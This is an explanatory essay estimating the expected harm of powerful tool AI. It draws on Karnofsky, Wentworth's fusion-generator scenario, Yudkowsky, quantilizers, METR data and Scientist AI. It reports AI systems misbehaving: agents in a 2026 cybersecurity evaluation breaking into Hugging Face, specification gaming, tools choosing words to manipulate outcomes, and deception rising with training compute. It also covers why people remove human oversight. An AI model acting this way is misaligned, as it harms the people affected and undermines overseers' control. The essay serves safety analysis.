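# Would Powerful Tool AI Fail Like a Nuclear Weapon or Like Ordinary Technology? Estimating Its Expected Harm

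## The fusion generator example and the question it raised

A tool AI is an artificial intelligence system that gives people information, predictions or designs and leaves any decisions and actions to them. An agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal. A navigation app that lists routes is a tool, and a self-driving car that picks a route and drives it is an agent.

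Since the early 2010s, writers on the risks of advanced AI have disagreed about whether a very capable system would be safe if its makers kept it as a tool. Part of the disagreement is about accidents. A tool AI can do damage only through the people who use its answers, but they may not see what is wrong with an answer until they have passed it on, or may never see it. How much this matters depends on the tool's expected harm, which is found by multiplying each possible outcome's probability by its harm and adding the results. Expected value is expected benefit minus expected harm. A tool that occasionally gives a wrong train time has a low expected harm, but one that might once give the public a weapon could have a high expected harm even if the chance is small.

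### Karnofsky's definition of a tool

The standard account of tool AI is Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). Karnofsky was then co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and the essay explained why it did not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. The Institute expected such an AI to have a utility function, a measure of success that it would reshape the world to maximise, and concluded that the outcome depended entirely on giving it the right one. Karnofsky objected that ordinary software, such as Google Maps, does not work this way.

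Google Maps considers many possible routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the result can change the settings, look at another route or ignore the app. The program does a lot of calculation, and does it better than the driver could, but it doesn't act to make the driver take the highest-scoring route. Nothing in its design would therefore lead it to "trick" the driver, as Karnofsky put it.

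He then described tools and agents as two-step programs that share their opening step:

- Both work out which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they already have.
- A tool then reports the calculation to the user: what the action is, what it would probably cause along the way, and which other actions also score well.
- An agent carries the action out.

Programmers can choose whether software displays a result or acts on it, if they can separate the calculation from what the software does next. Karnofsky thought this separation was possible for nearly all modern software. IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, could instead have displayed its candidate answers with a score beside each. In a discussion thread about the essay, *What exactly is the difference between a “tool” and an “agent”*, a commenter gave the example of a person who tells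 an agent "Take me to my house" but asks a tool for the quickest way there.

Karnofsky concluded from this that a general AI in tool mode could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than the same AI in agent mode. People could inspect its reasoning and test a plan before anyone acted on it. He ruled out deliberate deception, arguing that a program of this kind has no aims that deception would serve, but he allowed that it might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong answer at the top.

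Much of the early criticism did not address that claim and instead attacked the premise that tools would stay tools. Commenters in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, another thread about the essay, pointed out that a programmer can easily turn a tool into an agent, and that people already want agents. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, develops the economic side of this criticism. It also reports a different worry from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, which applies even to a tool that never becomes an agent. The summary that the user reads may omit the drawback that matters most to people, even if the tool has no motive to hide it.

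### The garage fusion generator

John Wentworth's *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020) centres on an omission of this sort. The story is set a few years after it was written and involves "GPT-N", an imagined successor to GPT-3, then the latest in its series of language models. A user asks GPT-N to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that a person could build in a garage to power a house. The user builds the generator, finds that it works exactly as described, and puts the plans online. Soon the whole world has cheap, clean electricity.

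The user never asked whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. Someone could, and GPT-N would have confirmed it if asked, but nothing else prompted it to mention the risk. Once the generator is in wide use, people are bound to work this out, and from then on anyone can build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

Nothing in the story malfunctions. The design is correct, GPT-N has no hostile purpose, and the user means well and, by ordinary standards, has done a good deed. The answer is true and useful, but it contains a hazard that the user did not ask for and does not see.

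Wentworth used the story to argue against a common proposal for making AI safer, which is to limit a system to actions that people can undo. Nobody can undo telling someone something, and a system that may not share information can do hardly anything useful. The limit therefore either fails to cover the dangerous case or makes the AI pointless. He added that people do not fully understand what they want and cannot work out all the consequences of a large change. They usually lose only some money or time as a result, but with a sufficiently powerful tool, these failings could lead to large, permanent changes.

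Wentworth concluded from this that a tool AI, like a table saw, is safe "if-and-only-if the operator uses it safely". For a table saw that is usually good enough, because anyone can see what the blade might do. He argued that powerful AI is different because people will value it most for problems too complicated for them to reason about unaided, and those are also the problems on which they are least likely to know what could go wrong. So if safety depends on the user asking the right questions, the tool is least safe where it is most useful. He compared this situation to a two-year-old playing on top of the saw.

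He left open the possibility of a safe tool. Some table saws stop automatically when skin touches the blade because a designer thought about fingers in advance, and he preferred having designers ask the right questions once to having users ask them every time. He also noted that weak systems avoid the problem, since an AI that cannot design a fusion generator also cannot reveal how to build a warhead in a garage.

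People can fail to understand a problem without being in danger from its solution. No driver can compute the traffic flows of a large city, but a bad route usually just makes the driver late. Wentworth's argument supports the claim that users of a powerful tool often could not certify an answer as safe, but it does not show how many such answers would be dangerous, or how dangerous they would be.

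Readers also disagreed about what kind of accident the story describes. One suggested letting only the tool's designers use it. A reply agreed that open access would be reckless, since the tool could also produce warhead plans on request, but argued that restricting access would not be enough, because a small, careful group that wanted to help the world might ask for the generator and forget to ask whether its design could be used to make a bomb. A later commenter thought the story had little to do with an AI that fails to do what people want. This commenter saw the problem as a very dangerous technology reaching everybody, which calls for remedies against misuse, such as not releasing the model for anyone to download and run. The two readings fit different moments in the story. First, someone makes an innocent request and the tool produces what was asked for. Later, somebody else turns the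 published design into a weapon, which causes the explosion. Any estimate of the danger has to cover both moments, because a hazardous answer does no harm until someone uses it.

### The objection and the question

The sharpest objection in the comments on *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* was that its conclusion is trivially true. "Nothing is inherently safe," a commenter wrote; a knife is a tool, and nobody would give one to a baby. The case for tool AI was that a tool would not work against its users, which would remove one class of risk, not that bad outcomes were impossible. To justify worrying about the remaining risk, an argument would have to show that working on it has high expected value, or at least that its probability multiplied by its harm is reasonably high, and a story in which something goes wrong shows neither.

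Wentworth replied that if safety is left to each user, mistakes will certainly happen, and regularly. He compared the situation to cockpit levers that are easy to confuse and to rolling a die repeatedly. The commenter found this clearer but too strong, suspecting that accident rates had been falling for centuries and could keep falling. Even if Wentworth was right, his reply dealt with only half of the demand, because the regular mistakes may be small. People cut themselves on kitchen knives every day, but the harm is small enough that they keep using them.

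Another commenter, who said they somehow agreed with both, wrote that a strong tool AI would offer its users many possibilities, and that it was unclear how close the harmful ones would be to the helpful ones. The commenter considered this reason enough for serious concern but was still trying to estimate the expected value of powerful tools. They asked whether the tools' failures would be like thermonuclear weapons, as in the post, or whether mistakes would "generally look different." The next reply refined the comparison with aircraft controls but gave no estimate.

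### Two distinctions within the question

The harm from a thermonuclear explosion is both concentrated and irreversible, two properties that do not always occur together. Harm is concentrated when one event causes all of it, and diffuse when it builds up from many small losses spread over many people or years. It is irreversible when nobody can restore what is lost, and recoverable when money, repair or time can mostly put it right. AI failures could cause harm with any of the four combinations of these properties.

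The harm from the garage warhead is concentrated and irreversible. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives an example of harm that is concentrated but recoverable, the losses of the trading firm Knight Capital. Firms that trade at high speed can't have many people in the decision loop, so when a program goes wrong, losses can mount before anyone finds the fault. Knight's program placed trades itself, so it was an agent, but bad advice from a tool AI to a single large investor could do similar damage. The loss falls on one firm or investor all at once, but new investment can replace the money.

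Navigation apps illustrate harm that is diffuse and recoverable. When each driver takes their own quickest route, everyone's journey can become slower, an effect known as Braess's paradox. The same essay reports that people in Los Angeles and elsewhere regularly blame Google Maps and Waze for making traffic worse in this way. Each driver loses a few minutes, and a change to the routing rules could clear the streets again.

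Diffuse harm can also be hard to undo. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* mentions drivers who follow GPS directions as an example of people losing a skill because a machine does the work for them. That example is mild because a driver can relearn to read a map in a few weekends, but a society that had lost a more difficult skill might have nobody left to teach it. The harm would be worse if the fusion generator leaked radiation, which a commenter on the post listed among the dangers that might go unnoticed in a design. A slight leak in millions of homes would produce no single disaster, and a recall would come too late for those already ill.

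Separating the two properties matters for estimation. Diffuse harms leave a record of many cases from which people can estimate a rate, though each case may be too small to attract attention. A concentrated harm may leave no record before the first disaster, and people can safely rely on learning from that first case only if its harm is reversible. The comparison with a thermonuclear weapon also involves the size of the harm, which neither property determines, as Knight Capital shows. A *thermonuclear-style failure* is a rare failure that causes very large, irreversible harm. An *ordinary failure* causes limited harm that people notice and can mostly put right. Diffuse, irreversible harms fit neither description well, so a simple choice between the two would miss them.

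The scenario also makes it easy to confuse irreversible disclosure with irreversible harm. As Wentworth said, nobody can unpublish a design. The same is true of a software flaw, but a patch can make knowledge of the flaw nearly useless. Whether a dangerous answer causes permanent damage depends partly on what people can do once it is public.

### From a request to a harm

The commenter's demand for probability times harm becomes easier to meet if the probability is broken into steps. For each kind of hazard that a tool's answers might contain:

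**expected yearly harm = N × h × u × d × L**

- *N*, the number of uses, is how many times a year people put a request to the tool and receive an answer.
- *h*, the hazard rate, is the chance that a single use yields an answer with this kind of hazard in it.
- *u* is the chance that the hazard passes unnoticed or unblocked, because neither the tool, the user nor any reviewer catches it and stops it.
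- *d* is the chance that somebody, by accident or on purpose, then turns the hazard into actual damage, which may take materials, skill and time.
- *L* is the average loss in the cases where damage occurs, after containment, meaning whatever limits the harm once people know of the danger, such as a patch, a recall, a vaccine or restricted access.

Each chance is conditional on the steps before it, so *u* applies only to answers that contain the hazard, and *d* only to hazards that got past everyone. The tool's total is the sum over all kinds of hazard. A single average across them would mislead, because a hazard that is unusually hard to notice might also be unusually destructive. If one user publishes a design and thousands of people build it, the damage from all the copies belongs in *L* for that one use, and a second release of the same design adds little harm.

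The sum also shows that the 2020 question is ambiguous. What mistakes "generally" look like depends on how often each kind occurs, while expected value depends on how much harm each kind contributes. Take an invented tool with two hazards. One causes a loss of $1,000 a million times a year, which comes to $1 billion. The other causes a loss of $1 trillion once a century on average, or $10 billion a year. Virtually every mistake this tool leads to is ordinary, but about nine tenths of its expected harm comes from the rare disaster. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events make up much or most of the total. If the disaster were a hundred times rarer, the ordinary mistakes would account for about nine tenths of the expected harm instead.

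In the fusion story, Wentworth fixes nearly all of these quantities by assumption. He assumes that a single use is enough, the answer contains the hazard, nobody notices it, conversion into a weapon is "only a matter of time", and nothing limits the damage afterwards. This is a fair way to show that a helpful answer can lead to catastrophe, but the result depends on every one of these assumptions. If the bomb needed a material that no private person could obtain, the same answer would leave the world with cheap electricity and few, if any, new warheads.

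## How a tool produces its answers, and what changes when it can act

How often a tool's answers are dangerous depends partly on how it produces them. Some tools search for the answer that scores best on a measure of success. Others imitate what a person would write, as the language model in the fusion generator story does. A searching tool can find a dangerous answer because its measure leaves something out, and an imitating tool can copy an author who overlooked a danger. Either kind becomes an agent once somebody connects it to a program that carries out its answers.

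### Karnofsky's sketch of a searching tool

In May 2011, a year before his essay on the Singularity Institute, Karnofsky debated the idea of a tool by email with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to create Skype. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) later published the exchange. It contains a short program for what Karnofsky called a "Google Maps AGI", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The program has four steps:

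1. It turns the user's request into a scoring rule, which gives every outcome a number for how well it meets the request.
2. It goes through the possible actions one at a time and predicts the outcome of each from a fixed body of data.
3. It scores each predicted outcome and remembers the action with the highest score so far.
4. When it has tried every action, it reports the one it remembered.

Karnofsky thought the tool's first step only required understanding what the speaker wants as well as a person would. The tool's report, like a route map, would break the action into parts and show predictions for different times and under different assumptions. Only the prediction function had to exceed what people and computers could already do, and he expected programmers to build it by copying how humans predict and running that method on better hardware. He asked which of these functions worried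 Tallinn.

Tallinn was concerned about the prediction function. It had to contain nearly all of the program's intelligence, so he thought every potential problem was hidden there. He asked what the program would do with a very hard question, such as a famous open problem in mathematics, and what would stop it from taking over other resources to answer it. Karnofsky replied that any program that compares actions has to estimate their consequences without performing them, as people do. He saw prediction as a formula applied to data, and couldn't see how it would risk interfering directly with the world.

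But he also wrote that the program would be "an enormously dangerous entity" because it would help its users get whatever they wanted. He worried more about a person using it to gain control of the world than about the program acting by itself. He thought it would be safe if its users had good intentions and accepted checks on their power.

The four steps show why the fusion generator is a counterexample to that last claim. A scoring rule built from "cheap, simple and able to power a house" ignores how easily a design converts into a bomb, so if the safer design costs slightly more, the program ranks the dangerous one first. Karnofsky's users could add a constraint and run the search again, as a driver might ask for a route without tolls, but they would have to know which constraint was missing.

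### Yudkowsky's objections and Karnofsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered the proposal in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He first argued that no real system could follow the instruction to try every possible action. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Route planners use heuristics to choose which routes to examine, and some of the faster methods guarantee only that the result is within a known factor of the best one. His other example was the Rubik's Cube. Anyone can count the moves in a proposed solution, but it took researchers about 30 years to prove that some positions need 20 moves and to find a method that solves every position in 20 or fewer.

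He concluded that the answer to a general problem depends on the scoring rule and on which answers the search method can easily produce, so nobody can work out the hazard rate from the request alone. Two tools with the same request and scoring rule might propose different generators, only one of which can be converted into a bomb.

His other main objection was to relying on the tool's report of its reasons. A chess computer's full reasons for recommending a move are a tree of billions of possible continuations. A tool that proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer may have reasons that no person can check. Its designers might add understandability to the scoring rule, but the tool would then choose its explanations for their effect on the reader.

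Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an example from a commenter, Viliam_Bur. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool replies that the patient will soon die, that nothing can prevent it, and that this prediction is 99.999% reliable. The patient commits suicide. The disease is gone, the cure cost nothing and the prediction came true, so the answer scores perfectly. Rewarding good outcomes instead of accurate predictions would create a different problem, since the tool might then tell the user something false to bring about a good outcome.

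This example works only if the tool chooses its words by predicting their effect on the listener. In the comments on Yudkowsky's reply, Karnofsky proposed a tool that would instead print its plan by a fixed procedure with no scoring rule of its own. It would answer questions about the plan in the same way and contain no code for carrying the plan out. People would examine the output and adjust the program until its plans looked safe before using them.

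Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed procedure could produce a useful report on a plan's consequences. He imagined asking for a plan to get his grandmother out of a burning house, where one plan destroys her music collection and another saves it. A useful report would include that difference. But every action has far more consequences than anyone could read about, so the tool has to select which ones to report. To select well, it needs information about what people value. The report on the fusion generator fails at this selection.

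Karnofsky granted that these problems sounded very hard in the abstract, but replied that software developers solve them regularly. His example was Google Maps, which has a limited set of inputs. A printout of its calculations would mean nothing to him, but the route map lets him understand its prediction and see roughly why it chose that route. Developers build an interface, watch what the program does and revise it, and he thought this was both faster and safer than trying to prove a program safe before ever running it. Yudkowsky countered with the winner of the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar competition to predict which films people would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought it would be much harder to say why it recommended a film. Karnofsky suspected that its makers had good interfaces for understanding its recommendations. Another commenter pointed out that developers of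 cryptography and space shuttle navigation try to prove their programs correct first, because the consequences of mistakes are so severe.

Repeated testing removes the faults that testers can see. A driver learns within the hour that a route was bad, and complaints from many drivers tell the developers what to fix. The fusion generator would pass every test its builder thought of, because it does what the builder asked. Karnofsky's method should therefore make ordinary failures rarer over time, but it offers much less protection against a hazard that nobody notices until thousands of people have the design.

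### A tool that imitates people

The "GPT-N" in the fusion story is a language model with no list of actions and no explicit scoring rule. It learns to predict text that people have written, and it answers a request by continuing the text plausibly. A commenter on *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* showed why such a model may be less careful than the average person, although it sounds safer because a model that writes what a person would write should be about as careful as that person.

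Suppose that every easy design for a fusion reactor also makes a bomb. Of the people able to invent one, 99% would notice this and stay silent, while the other 1% would miss it and publish an article beginning "To make a fusion reactor". When a user who wants the design prompts the model with those words, the model continues as the author of such an article would. Only inventors who missed the danger wrote these articles, so the model always imitates one of them. The commenter added that the same selection would apply to other dangers, such as a design that leaks radiation.

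The effect weakens if some careful inventors publish too. Let *r* be the chance that an inventor who has seen the danger publishes anyway. The share of articles by authors who missed it is then 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99*r*). This share is 100% when *r* is zero, about half when *r* is 1%, and about 9% when *r* is 10%. Selection for carelessness is therefore strongest when a danger is so serious that almost everybody who notices it keeps quiet. The design is just as dangerous whoever publishes it, but an author who knows about the bomb may include a warning, and then the hazard is no longer hidden.

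The percentages are invented, and the example assumes that the model can design a reactor. The same commenter doubted this, because the model would learn from statements that nobody has built a working reactor, along with fiction and the work of cranks. A reply suggested labelling every training document with its year and subject, then asking for a peer-reviewed physics paper from 2040. That might exclude the cranks' work, but peer-reviewed papers are also written by people who decided to publish, so the selection for carelessness would remain.

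Selection of this kind has a mathematical limit. If it keeps 1% of cases, it can raise the share of any one type of case at most a hundredfold, and only by keeping every case of that type. The example reaches this limit, because 1% of inventors publish and asking for a published design raises the share of careless authors from 1% to 100%.

### The quantilizer bound

Jessica Taylor had already used this limit to design a safer kind of AI, the quantilizer. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), introduced her work. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by their likelihood. It ranks these actions by the scoring rule, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random in proportion to the original weights. With *q* = 1 it imitates people, and as *q* approaches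 zero it comes to always take the highest-scoring action available.

In MIRI's example, an AI told to reduce cancer rates could score well by increasing the rate of some other fatal disease. A system that always took the highest-scoring action might choose this plan. A quantilizer is less likely to choose it because people would hardly ever propose such a plan.

To derive the bound, let *P(a)* be the chance that the base distribution produces action *a*, and *Q(a)* the chance that the quantilizer chooses it. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total chance of *q*, so it divides each one's chance by *q* to make them add up to 1. Actions below the cut-off get zero, and an action that straddles the cut-off gets only part of its share. For every action, then:

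**Q(a) ≤ P(a) / q**

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proves this step formally. Now let *C(a)* be the cost of an action that the scoring rule fails to measure, and assume that it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *C(a)* and adding up over all actions gives:

**Σ Q(a)C(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a)C(a)**

The left side is the quantilizer's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the expected cost of imitating people. Quantilizing raises expected cost by at most a factor of 1/*q*, no matter what the scoring rule omits. With *q* = 0.01 the factor is 100, so if human-like actions cause $2 of unmeasured harm on average, the quantilizer's actions cause at most $200 on average.

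The bound also limits how often a hazard appears, if each answer is scored 1 when it contains the hazard and 0 when it does not. A hazard found in one in a million human designs would appear in at most one in 10,000 of the quantilizer's designs. If 1% of human designs contained it, the limit would be 100% and the bound would give no protection, as happened with the careless inventors.

A simple approximation is to generate 100 human-like answers and give the user the one with the highest score. A particular answer is at most 100 times as likely to be among the 100 as to appear in a single draw, so the same factor applies.

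The guarantee holds only if somebody knows a base distribution that is safe on average. If human-like actions already include a small chance of catastrophe, the quantilizer may multiply that chance by 100. Costs must also never be negative, because large benefits could then offset large harms in the average. Suppose half of the human-like actions do $1,000 of unmeasured damage and the other half bring $1,000 of unmeasured benefit. Their average cost is zero, but a quantilizer could choose only the damaging ones. Carey extends the guarantee to cases where unmeasured benefits have a known ceiling, but the resulting limit is weaker. The calculation also covers only a single choice, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary human actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

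For a powerful tool, the main difficulty is that the bound weakens as the answers become more unusual. If a person would come up with a working fusion generator once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would produce one at most once in 10 million. To make it a likely answer, *q* has to be close to one in a billion, and expected harm could then rise by a factor of up to about a billion. This is consistent with Wentworth's point that safety is easiest to promise for systems that do nothing remarkable.

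Experiments give quantilizers modest support. Carey tested them in two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, giving each system a measure of success that differed from the real aim. In the pinball game, a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. In all three tasks, systems that maximised the flawed measure did well on it but badly on the real aim, and the quantilizers beat them. But a quantilizer clearly improved on plain imitation in only one of the control tasks, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse. How to train a quantilizer is an open problem, according to a discussion in the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

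Developers do use a related method. After a language model has learned to imitate text, they train it further on human ratings of its answers. *Explained simply quantilizers*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that this training usually penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour. But the penalty applies to the average difference between the old and new behaviour, so it does not limit each answer separately. A model that has moved as far on average as a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 could give a one-in-a-million answer more than a third of the time, while the quantilizer would give it at most once in 10,000. Taylor's bound therefore describes well what a safe imitating tool would need, but we can infer little from it about the hazard rates of the models people use.

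### How a tool becomes an agent

Tallinn argued in 2011 that such a tool would be unstable even if it worked as Karnofsky described, because anyone could attach a trivial "master" program to it. The master program queries the tool for the action that would best advance its goal, carries out that action and repeats the process. Together the two programs are an agent, even though the tool still only answers questions. In Tallinn's example, the master program repeatedly queries the tool for which packets of data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

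Karnofsky agreed that this was probably possible. He thought that a program limited to sending data might achieve less than a well-funded, able-bodied person, and that people would have little reason to set one up. He called connecting a car to Google Maps "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". He expected that people would generally wait until they were very confident that software was safe before connecting it to something that acts. Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that most software already acts without asking. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and a computer moves data around its memory without showing the user a list of options.

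Tallinn's other argument was about competition. If several groups had such tools, each would want its own to be the most powerful and would try to reduce the time it spent waiting for a person to respond. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* develops this argument using Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Suppose a model works on a task for 50 minutes and a person checks the result for 10. If the model becomes ten times faster, its part takes 5 minutes, and the person's share of the total time rises from one sixth to two thirds. As the AI improves, its owner therefore gains more by removing the person.

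People can also make the results worse. Branwen describes "advanced chess", in which a person and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, people mainly picked among the computer's suggestions. By Branwen's account, human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games from around 2007.

Branwen adds that agents should become more intelligent than tools, because a system that can act can choose which data to collect and which experiment to run next. An agent that gains nothing by acting can simply answer questions, so it need never be worse than a tool. Regulation or the fear of a rare, very large loss might slow the shift from tools to agents, but Branwen expects people to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse. *Tools want to become agents* (2014) describes another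 way the shift could happen. A tool looking for the best plan should consider all its owner's resources, including itself, so its best plan may be for the owner to run it as an agent.

### Agents in late 2026

Tallinn's master program is now a common product. In a typical AI agent, a language model proposes a step, a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result, and the model then proposes the next step. Companies also train models specifically for this work. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that companies do this because users want agents, and that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent anyway.

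The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon used by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months in METR's original chart. The article reports that the updated chart, which adds much longer tasks, shows some abilities still growing exponentially. As tasks grow longer, a person who approves every step loses more of the benefit of delegating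 them, as Branwen's argument predicts.

The trend is more certain than the individual figures. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

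AI agents also seem to complete shorter tasks inside companies than the tests suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated length of tasks that a model completes 80% of the time was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. If Naam is right, people still check agents' work much more often than the test results suggest. That would slow the change from tools to agents but not reverse it, since both companies do delegate tasks to AI.

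People have the most reason to stay involved where success is hard to check. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Branwen's prediction made an exception for agents that are considerably worse, and that exception still seems to apply to tasks that depend on judgement.

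Tallinn also predicted that developers would use early versions of an AI to build later ones, much as programmers use compilers to compile new compilers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at the company that makes the Claude models. According to the summary in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate well. The estimate supports Tallinn's prediction, but it also fits Karnofsky's reply that people would work alongside their programs rather than leave a program to rewrite itself.

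Karnofsky's expectation about caution has held up less well. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, an incident METR later investigated. People had given those agents the means to act before anyone could be very confident what they would do.

### Scientist AI

Some researchers still want to build powerful systems that do not act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI", which would explain the world without trying to change it or please anyone. Its world model would generate theories to explain the available data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Both would account for uncertainty, so if several theories fitted the data equally well, the answer would reflect all of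 them.

The design addresses several of the problems Yudkowsky raised. The system could calculate its answer for an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect, to avoid predictions that come true because someone hears them, as in the example of the patient. Its reports would start with a summary, and a person or another AI could then ask for the justification of each step. Bengio and colleagues also argue that the training objective has a single best solution, so more computing power would bring the system closer to it. Experiments suggest that current systems, by contrast, become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power.

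They also dispute Branwen's claim that intelligence requires action. A scientist needs to choose good experiments, but they argue that a system can work out which experiment would be most informative from its probabilities alone and leave people to run it. They do not expect Scientist AI to replace every agent. One of its main uses would be as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the probability is too high.

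A Scientist AI would not automatically solve the fusion generator problem, because a system that gives honest probabilities can correctly answer "Will this generator work?" without mentioning bombs. The guardrail is more promising, because designers could apply it to answers as well as actions and have it check for harm every time, as Wentworth wanted a safe table saw to do. Its value would depend on how well designers define harm in advance and on whether its estimates are accurate for designs unlike any in the data.

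The 2025 paper is a research plan that supports these claims with arguments rather than tests of a working system. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. The industry has kept concentrating on agents, so even a successful Scientist AI might be used mainly to supervise them.

### Whether to count the harm that agents do

If people regularly turn tools into agents, an estimate of a tool's expected harm could include the harm those agents cause. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a reason to include it. It argues that language models do not themselves threaten human survival, but that their planning skill would speed up dangerous agents once those exist. It also considers whether researchers should develop agents sooner and planning tools more slowly, so that less of this skill is available when agents arrive.

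Whether to count an agent's actions in an estimate of the harm from tools depends on what the estimate is for. The commenter in 2020 wanted to know what the mistakes of powerful tools would look like. Including an agent's actions would distort that estimate, because an agent can do damage without any person choosing to follow its advice. A comparison of tools with agents should also leave those actions out of the estimate for tools, or it will count harm done by agents as harm done by tools.

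A company deciding whether to release a tool has a different problem, because it is responsible for what the release makes possible. It should add a separate term to the tool's expected harm:

**added yearly harm = w × A**

Here *w* is the chance that the release gives somebody an agent they would not otherwise have had, and *A* is that agent's expected yearly harm minus the harm of whatever its owner would have used instead. For a tool no better than the agents already on sale, *w* is close to zero. It could be close to 1 for a much more capable model that anyone can download, since writing the master program takes little skill. Keeping the term separate also shows which precautions would help. Restricting automated access to the tool lowers *w* but does not reduce the harm from a dangerous design that a person requests, reads and builds.

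A person who copies every answer into a computer without reading it is a borderline case, because they do the master program's work by hand. The resulting harm still belongs in the estimate for tools, because a person could have stopped it. In the formula for a tool's expected harm, this habit raises *u*, the chance that a hazard gets past everyone.

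## How often useful requests would lead to a hidden danger

Wentworth argued that users of a powerful tool are certain to run into hidden hazards. His critics replied that this depends on how many hazards users would encounter and how quickly people learn to avoid them. The dispute is about the hazard rate *h*, but neither side gave a number for it.

### Levers, dice and switches

Wentworth's first analogy was an aircraft, which he thought was the B-52 bomber. Its flap and landing gear levers were identical and side by side, so pilots coming in to land kept retracting the landing gear by accident. A little rubber wheel on the landing gear lever solved the problem. Wentworth blamed the design more than the pilots, because with levers like these somebody will sometimes pull the wrong one. He thought AI had the same problem in a far more severe form, since the systems people reach through it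 are much more complicated than an aircraft.

His second analogy was a die. A designer who deals with a safety problem rolls once, and if the roll is good, the system avoids that problem for every user, as with Wentworth's self-stopping table saw. If the designer leaves the problem to the users, every use is another roll, and some will be bad.

Designing a tool for safety addresses only the problems that the designer considered, as Wentworth noted, and each new version may bring a new chance of a mistake. Suppose a developer releases four models a year, each with a 1% chance of a serious design mistake. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such mistake is about 33%. Designing for safety is still far better than taking a chance at every use.

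The commenter who asked whether failures would be like thermonuclear weapons did not accept the lever analogy, because identical levers cause regular mistakes only if they are also close together. Pilots would seldom confuse two at opposite ends of a cockpit. Nobody had shown that a tool AI's harmful uses were close enough to its useful ones to cause regular mistakes.

Wentworth agreed that the analogy broke down, but his reason was that both levers do something pilots want. He replaced it with a panel of many levers, switches and dials. People discover that a certain combination extends the flaps and write down the instructions. But if some other switch is in the wrong position and it is between 4 and 5 pm on a Thursday, the same combination also retracts the landing gear, which nobody noticed before writing the instructions. Most settings do something useless or unwanted, and there are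 too many to check. Thirty two-way switches have about a billion combinations, which would take 34 years to test at one per second.

The panel partly answers the objection about distance, because the danger no longer depends on the user making a mistake. Unlike a pilot who grabs the wrong lever, the builder of the fusion generator gets exactly what he asked for. The useful design is also the dangerous one, so there is no distance between them.

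But the hazard rate depends on which requests people make, so counting bad combinations isn't enough to find it. Someone who follows well-tried instructions may never meet a bad combination, however many exist, while someone who asks for a new kind of machine tries an untested setting each time. The panel is therefore a reason to expect a higher hazard rate for novel designs than for routine questions, but it doesn't show how high either rate would be.

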